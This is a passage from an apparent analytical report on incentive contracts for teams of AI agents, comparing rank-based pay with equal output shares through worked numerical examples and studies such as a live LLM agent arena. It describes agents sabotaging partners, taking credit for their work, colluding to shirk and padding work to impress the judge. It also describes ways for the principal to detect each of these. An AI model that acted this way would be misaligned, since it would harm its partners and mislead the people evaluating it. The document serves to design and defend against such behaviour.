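An agent might also sabotage its partner without damaging the output, by persuading the judge that its partner did less or by taking credit for its partner's work. The table shows agent 1's average pay, before the cost of the sabotage, when a = 10, r = 2 and both agents have put in 10.

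| What agent 1 does | Equal shares | 75/25 | 90/10 | Fixed prize of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Destroys one unit of agent 2's work | 95 | 100 | 103 | 110 |
| Makes agent 2's work look one unit smaller | 100 | 105 | 108 | 110 |
| Takes credit for one unit of agent 2's work | 100 | 110 | 116 | 120 |

The efficient contract therefore protects the work but not the record of who did it. Only equal shares remove the motive for sabotage, collusion and work aimed at the judge.

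Two theoretical studies of teams that share output link sabotage to rewards for individual contributions. *Rational Sabotage in Cooperative Production with Heterogeneous Agents* (Bevia and Corchón, 2006) finds that rules which reward individual contributions give more incentive to sabotage than egalitarian rules. *Equal, proportional, and mixed sharing of cooperative production* (2014) finds no sabotage but possibly too little effort when most of the output is shared equally, and both sabotage and excessive effort when shares depend heavily on contributions. In the running example, destructive sabotage and excessive effort begin at the same gap, 1/r, so a principal that is unsure of r has another reason to choose a smaller gap.

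An agent gains less from harming one partner in a larger team, because the harm also helps everyone else in the team. With n agents and the efficient shares, making one partner's work look a unit smaller gains the agent about a/n, which is 5 in a team of two and 1 in a team of ten. But an agent that can do this to all nine partners at once gains 9, so a shared file that everyone depends on needs more protection than any one agent's notes.

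Sabotage can also arise without a ranking if the principal sets pay too late. In *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008), two agents each contribute to a project's chance of success and can raise or lower each other's costs. If the principal sets their pay before they affect each other's costs, they help each other as much as they can. If it sets pay afterwards, each harms the other as much as it can, because the principal will offer more to whichever agent has the lower costs.

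For example, suppose success is worth 180 and an agent bears a cost of 1,000p³/3 to add p to the probability of success. The principal does best by promising each agent 30 if the project succeeds. The project then succeeds 35% of the time, and each agent nets 8.7. If agent A doubles agent B's costs before the principal sets the payments, the principal promises A 40 and B 20, and A nets 9.3. If both agents do this, the chance of success falls to 24% and each nets 6.1. A commitment to equal pay removes the motive for this sabotage, even if the principal decides the amount later. A principal that prefers a ranking should at least announce the shares before work starts and not revise them when it learns how able each agent is.

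To detect sabotage, the principal can run the same agent on similar tasks with and without a partner that can access its files and messages. If the agent's work is reliably worse with the partner present, the principal should be able to tell from the agents' logs whether the partner deleted, altered or withheld something. Subtly withholding information leaves the fewest traces, and Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a Microsoft engineer who described colleagues doing this under a ranking-based review system.

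Chowdhury and Gürtler divide the remedies into those that reduce the benefit of sabotage, such as a smaller gap between prizes, and those that make sabotage harder or riskier. The second kind is often easier to apply to software agents than to people, because each agent can have its own workspace that the others cannot change, and software can record who wrote what. The judge should see the work and this record but not the agents' comments on each other. Hsueh finds in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* that several prizes can redirect sabotage toward weaker contestants, so they may also be better than one prize if the principal wants to find out which agent is best.

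### Collusion

If both agents cut their effort equally, each still comes first half the time, so the ranking looks the same as when they were working hard. Whether the agents gain depends on whether they are dividing a fixed prize or their output. The table compares a fixed prize of 200 with the 75/25 division of output when a = 10 and r = 2.

| Effort of each agent | Each nets, fixed prize | Each nets, output sharing |
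|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 9.5 |

Agents gain by holding back effort when the prize is fixed. When they share the output, they gain by holding back only if the principal keeps part of it. If the principal keeps 20%, cutting effort from 10 to 8 raises each agent's net payoff from 30 to 32.

If two agents who agree to shirk meet only once, each gains by breaking the agreement. When its partner puts in 1, an agent does best by putting in 4.4, which nets it 180 instead of the 99.5 it would get by also putting in 1. If the agents expect to meet again, the threat of returning to normal competition can keep them to the agreement. With these numbers, it does so if the chance of another task with the same partner is at least 62%. A more modest agreement to put in 5 each holds if that chance is at least 40%.

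Copies of one model might collude more easily than people do. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that AI systems may be better able to collude or make commitments, for instance by showing each other their code or reasoning. It adds that they may coordinate without communicating, in ways people would not expect and might therefore miss.

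A copy could also reason that its twin will choose whatever it chooses, and so compare only outcomes in which both make the same effort. With a fixed prize, it would then do almost nothing. With equal shares of the output, it would put in the efficient effort of 10, and the team would not need a ranking.

There is little evidence on whether copies of the same model collude more readily than different models, and no published experiment appears to have tested this in a contest for a prize. In Malenfant's game, copies of two models cooperated much as if each pair had decided together, but copies of Fable 5 did not. Copies can behave differently because their output is partly random and they may have different instructions.

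A principal can expose collusion by slipping in a third piece of work, the reference, which it produced itself at a known level of effort. If both agents put in an effort of 1 and the reference represents an effort of 10, the reference ranks first 98% of the time. The principal can deter collusion by withholding the prize from the agents whenever the reference wins, but it should give the money to a third party, because keeping it would give the principal a reason to favor its own reference.

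Changing partners between tasks and closing private channels also make agreements harder to sustain. The choice of agents may have the same effect. Debraj Ray and Marek Weretka find that a principal that has to rule out bad equilibria may prefer a team whose members are hostile to one another over one whose members care about each other. Dividing output is still the simplest remedy where possible.

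### Work aimed at the judge

An agent doesn't need to harm or conspire with anyone if it can impress the judge without improving the work. Suppose the agents in the running example can also spend effort on polish, which costs the same as real work and adds nothing to output. Let φ (phi) be the effect of a unit of polish on the judge compared with a unit of real work. Real work brings an agent a/2 through its share of the output and arg/2 through its rank, while polish brings only φarg/2. Polish therefore pays if

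φ > 1 + 1/(rg)

In a team of two at the efficient gap, agents work on polish only if it impresses the judge more than twice as much as real work does. With a fixed prize, polish only has to impress the judge slightly more than real work. Output sharing protects large teams less because each agent's share of the output is smaller. At the efficient gap, the threshold for n agents is n/(n − 1), or about 1.11 for a team of ten.

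When polish is effective enough, ranking can do worse than equal shares. With a = 10, r = 2, shares of 75/25 and φ = 3, each agent puts in about 5.6 units of real work and 1.9 of polish, and the surplus is 56, compared with 75 under equal shares. If the principal narrows the shares to 62.5/37.5, polish is no longer worthwhile, each agent puts in 7.5 units of real work, and the surplus is 94. The principal can estimate φ from the two earlier calibrations, one with extra effort and one with padding, if it also records how many tokens each used.

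*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about prizes. In its model, contestants divide their effort between creative work, which is more productive for abler people, and mechanistic work, such as trying one standard setting after another. Mechanistic work raises measured performance equally for everyone, and better AI tools make it more productive. The principal wants creative work but sees only performance. Contestants care about their rank and, to some extent, about performance itself.

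Contestants do more mechanistic work than people working alone, and all but the weakest also do more creative work. As AI tools improve, mechanistic work crowds out creative work until everyone does only mechanistic work. All contestants then perform equally well on average, so the ranking carries no information about ability.

Evidence from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, fits part of this account. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 programs from 28 competitions. Expert contestants used roughly 50% more creative techniques than other contestants, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. The competitions ran from 2010 to 2021, so this evidence cannot show whether strong AI tools make rankings uninformative. The programs also came from the roughly 3% of entries with public code, and people who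 publish their code may work differently from those who don't.

Qiu and colleagues propose steeper prizes as a remedy. Contestants then aim for higher performance, and more of them turn to creative work because mechanistic work yields diminishing returns. In the polish example, flatter prizes work better because each unit of polish is as effective as the last. The choice therefore depends on whether more polish eventually stops impressing the judge. A principal can check this by padding a report once, twice and three times and seeing whether the win rate keeps rising. Even if it levels off, steeper prizes make sabotage more attractive, so they suit agents that cannot affect one another.

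Qiu and colleagues also recommend changing the task so that agents cannot do well through routine work alone. To catch work aimed at the judge, the principal can have a slower, more careful judge re-examine a random sample of the output. If the agents that usually come first do no better than the others in this sample, they have probably been tailoring their work to the ordinary judge.

### A live arena with 22 agents

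Agents can also learn to exploit the payment rule, particularly when it is complicated. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) studies AITRAP, a public platform where 22 agents, each running a different commercial model, extend a shared network of reasoning steps. The study covers nine days in October 2026, when the network had about 96,000 steps.

The platform pays credits by formula. An agent earns 100 credits for deepening an existing line of reasoning, 50 for rebuilding a line, and 40 for starting a branch or merging two lines. The author of the preceding step receives a commission, and a progressive tax takes 25% to 75% of each day's earnings. Agents also earn a bonus for continuing another agent's line once it is at least four steps deep.

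On 19 October, the top four agents held 97.2% of the total activity score, which measures accumulated credits after taxes and bonuses. The platform then made the tax less steep, raised the rewards for merging and rebuilding, and changed how its software chose actions for some agents. By 25 October, the top four held 49.4%, but the top ten of the 22 agents still held over 92%, compared with the 45% they would hold if all scores were equal.

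An agent's score could be far out of proportion to the number of steps it wrote. One agent wrote 3,533 steps and scored 178, while another scored 7,782 with only eight steps. These differences don't show that agents were gaming the rules. Deepening was both the most common action and the most highly rewarded, but the software had a built-in preference for it until 21 October.

The clearest finding is that the platform paid a smaller bonus than it announced. Continuing a deep line was supposed to multiply the reward by ten, but the code typically multiplied it by 2.85, paying 285 instead of 100, and only if four conditions held. One condition was meant to stop agents from collecting the bonus by continuing their own work. But each step could earn the bonus only once, and an agent that continued its own step used up that chance, so a different agent that continued the step later got no bonus.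 Some steps met all four conditions and still earned no bonus, for reasons Lei and Lei could not establish.

The study has serious limits. Its first author built the platform, made the rule changes and created the four steps that illustrate the bonus. The changes came within two days of each other, so nobody can tell which one reduced the top four's share. The platform also pays by formula, not by a judge's ranking. The study's main practical lesson for ranking-based pay is to check that the payment code matches the announced rule. If it doesn't, agents that read the announcement will respond to a different rule from agents that learn from their payments. Before using a contract, the principal should run made-up cases through the payment software and compare the results with the written rule. These cases should include ties, an agent that builds on its own work and two agents with one owner.

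### Actions the principal does not know about

All the remedies so far address tricks that the principal has thought of. The most serious theoretical objection to ranking is that agents may have tricks it hasn't thought of. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) studies a principal that knows only some of the actions its agents can take. The principal judges each contract by its guarantee, which is the worst result consistent with what the principal knows.

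Dai and Toikka (2017), the working-paper version, introduce the argument with a tournament. Two agents compete for a bonus, which goes to the one with the higher output and is split if they tie. Each agent also has an action that the principal doesn't know about. It takes no effort and, if the other agent works normally, guarantees first place, perhaps by taking credit for the other's output. If both agents use it, they produce nothing and tie.

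If only one of the two agents uses the trick, it gets the whole bonus and its partner gets nothing. If both use it, each gets half. In the only equilibrium, both therefore use it, and the principal pays the full bonus for no output.

Dividing output by rank fails in the same way, but in stages. Suppose both agents put in 10 under the 75/25 contract, and each finds a free trick that secures first place. If one agent uses its trick, output falls from 200 to 140, but that agent gets 75% of 140, or 105, which is more than the 100 it got before. If both use their tricks, output falls to 80 and each gets 40. An agent that stopped would get 25% of 140, or 35, so neither stops. A second trick of the same kind could reduce output from 80 to 32, and after five tricks only 2 would remain. Dai and Toikka's general proof uses a similar chain of actions.

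To rule out such chains, a contract has to align the agents' interests, so that no agent gains from a change that makes another worse off. If the contract must also be balanced, meaning that the payments add up to the output, it has to give each agent a fixed share. Dai and Toikka prove that no balanced contract has a better guarantee than fixed shares. In the running example, the guaranteed surplus is zero under any division by rank.

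Keeping the agents apart may not remove the objection, because they may still have a way of shirking that the principal doesn't know about. *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) considers agents that cannot affect each other and a principal that pays them and keeps the rest. Suppose a success is worth 100, and the only action the principal knows costs an agent 25 and always succeeds. The agents may also have a free action that succeeds slightly more than half the time. The table shows what the principal keeps per agent.

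| Pay for a success | Both work | Both shirk |
|---|---|---|
| 50, whatever the partner does | 50 | 25 |
| 60 if the partner fails, 40 if it succeeds | 60 | 25 |
| 50 if the partner succeeds, otherwise nothing | 50 | 37.5 |

Relative pay, in the second row, is the cheapest when both agents work, but it gives no better protection than individual pay when both shirk. Joint pay gives better protection because an agent often goes unpaid when its partner shirks. Kambhampati proves that joint pay has the best guarantee when two similar agents can each succeed or fail. Joint pay also encourages an agent to shirk more when its partner shirks, which reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it if the principal sets the pay carefully.

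The reply to both results is that safety has a price. Fixed shares bring back free-riding, as Dai and Toikka acknowledge. Their formula for the guarantee, when each agent has a known action that costs nothing, is the highest value of

output − Σ c_i/α_i

over the known actions, where c_i is agent i's cost and α_i its share. For two agents with equal shares and a = 10, this is 50. Each agent puts in 5 at a cost of 12.5, and output is 100. If an agent finds a free shortcut that lowers output by just under 25, it loses slightly less than 12.5 in pay and saves 12.5, so it takes the shortcut. When both do so, about 50 is left.

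The guarantee in this example is 50 for any number of agents, including one, and any shares the principal sets. A principal that cared only about the worst case would therefore have no reason to form a team, even though ten agents could produce a surplus of 500. Dai and Toikka similarly conclude that only sufficiently profitable teams are worth forming when the principal wants a guarantee.

The worst case is also more relevant to some teams than to others. An agent that can only write to its own file has fewer ways to harm its partner than a colleague in an office does. But even fixed shares may not be safe enough. AISI points out that an earlier single-agent result assumes no action can severely harm the principal, and AISI lists contracts for agents that can take such actions as an open problem. In Dai and Toikka's model, too, the worst possible output is worth zero, but an agent that deletes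 a customer database does more damage than one that produces nothing.

### Choosing between ranking and equal shares

A principal can weigh the two rules by estimating the chance that the agents have a way of sabotaging one another that it hasn't blocked. Suppose such sabotage would wipe out the whole surplus under ranking, while under equal shares nobody would have a reason to use it. Ranking is then better on average if the chance is below

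1 − (surplus with equal shares)/(surplus with ranking)

The table gives this limit for the running example. The principal uses the best shares that limited liability allows.

| Agents | r = 0.25 | r = 0.585 | r from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 22% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 60% | 64% |
| 10 | 65% | 78% | 81% |

For two agents that edit the same files, equal shares are usually better, because a ranking adds at most a third to the surplus and one overlooked way of gaming it could wipe out the whole surplus. For ten agents in separate workspaces, free-riding is the bigger danger, so even an imprecise ranking is worth using. Precision matters less than team size, but the ranking has to measure real work. If a principal finds that polish raises an agent's rank more effectively than real effort does, it should fix the judge before ranking a large team, since large teams have the least protection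 against this problem.

Large teams also have more pairs of agents that could interfere with each other, so sabotage becomes more likely as teams grow unless the workspaces are separate. If the agents need to build on each other's work, the principal can use half the efficient gap. With two agents and r = 2, this means shares of 62.5/37.5, which achieve 94% of the attainable surplus. Each agent then loses 2.5 for every unit of its partner's work it destroys and gains 2.5 for every unit it helps its partner add.
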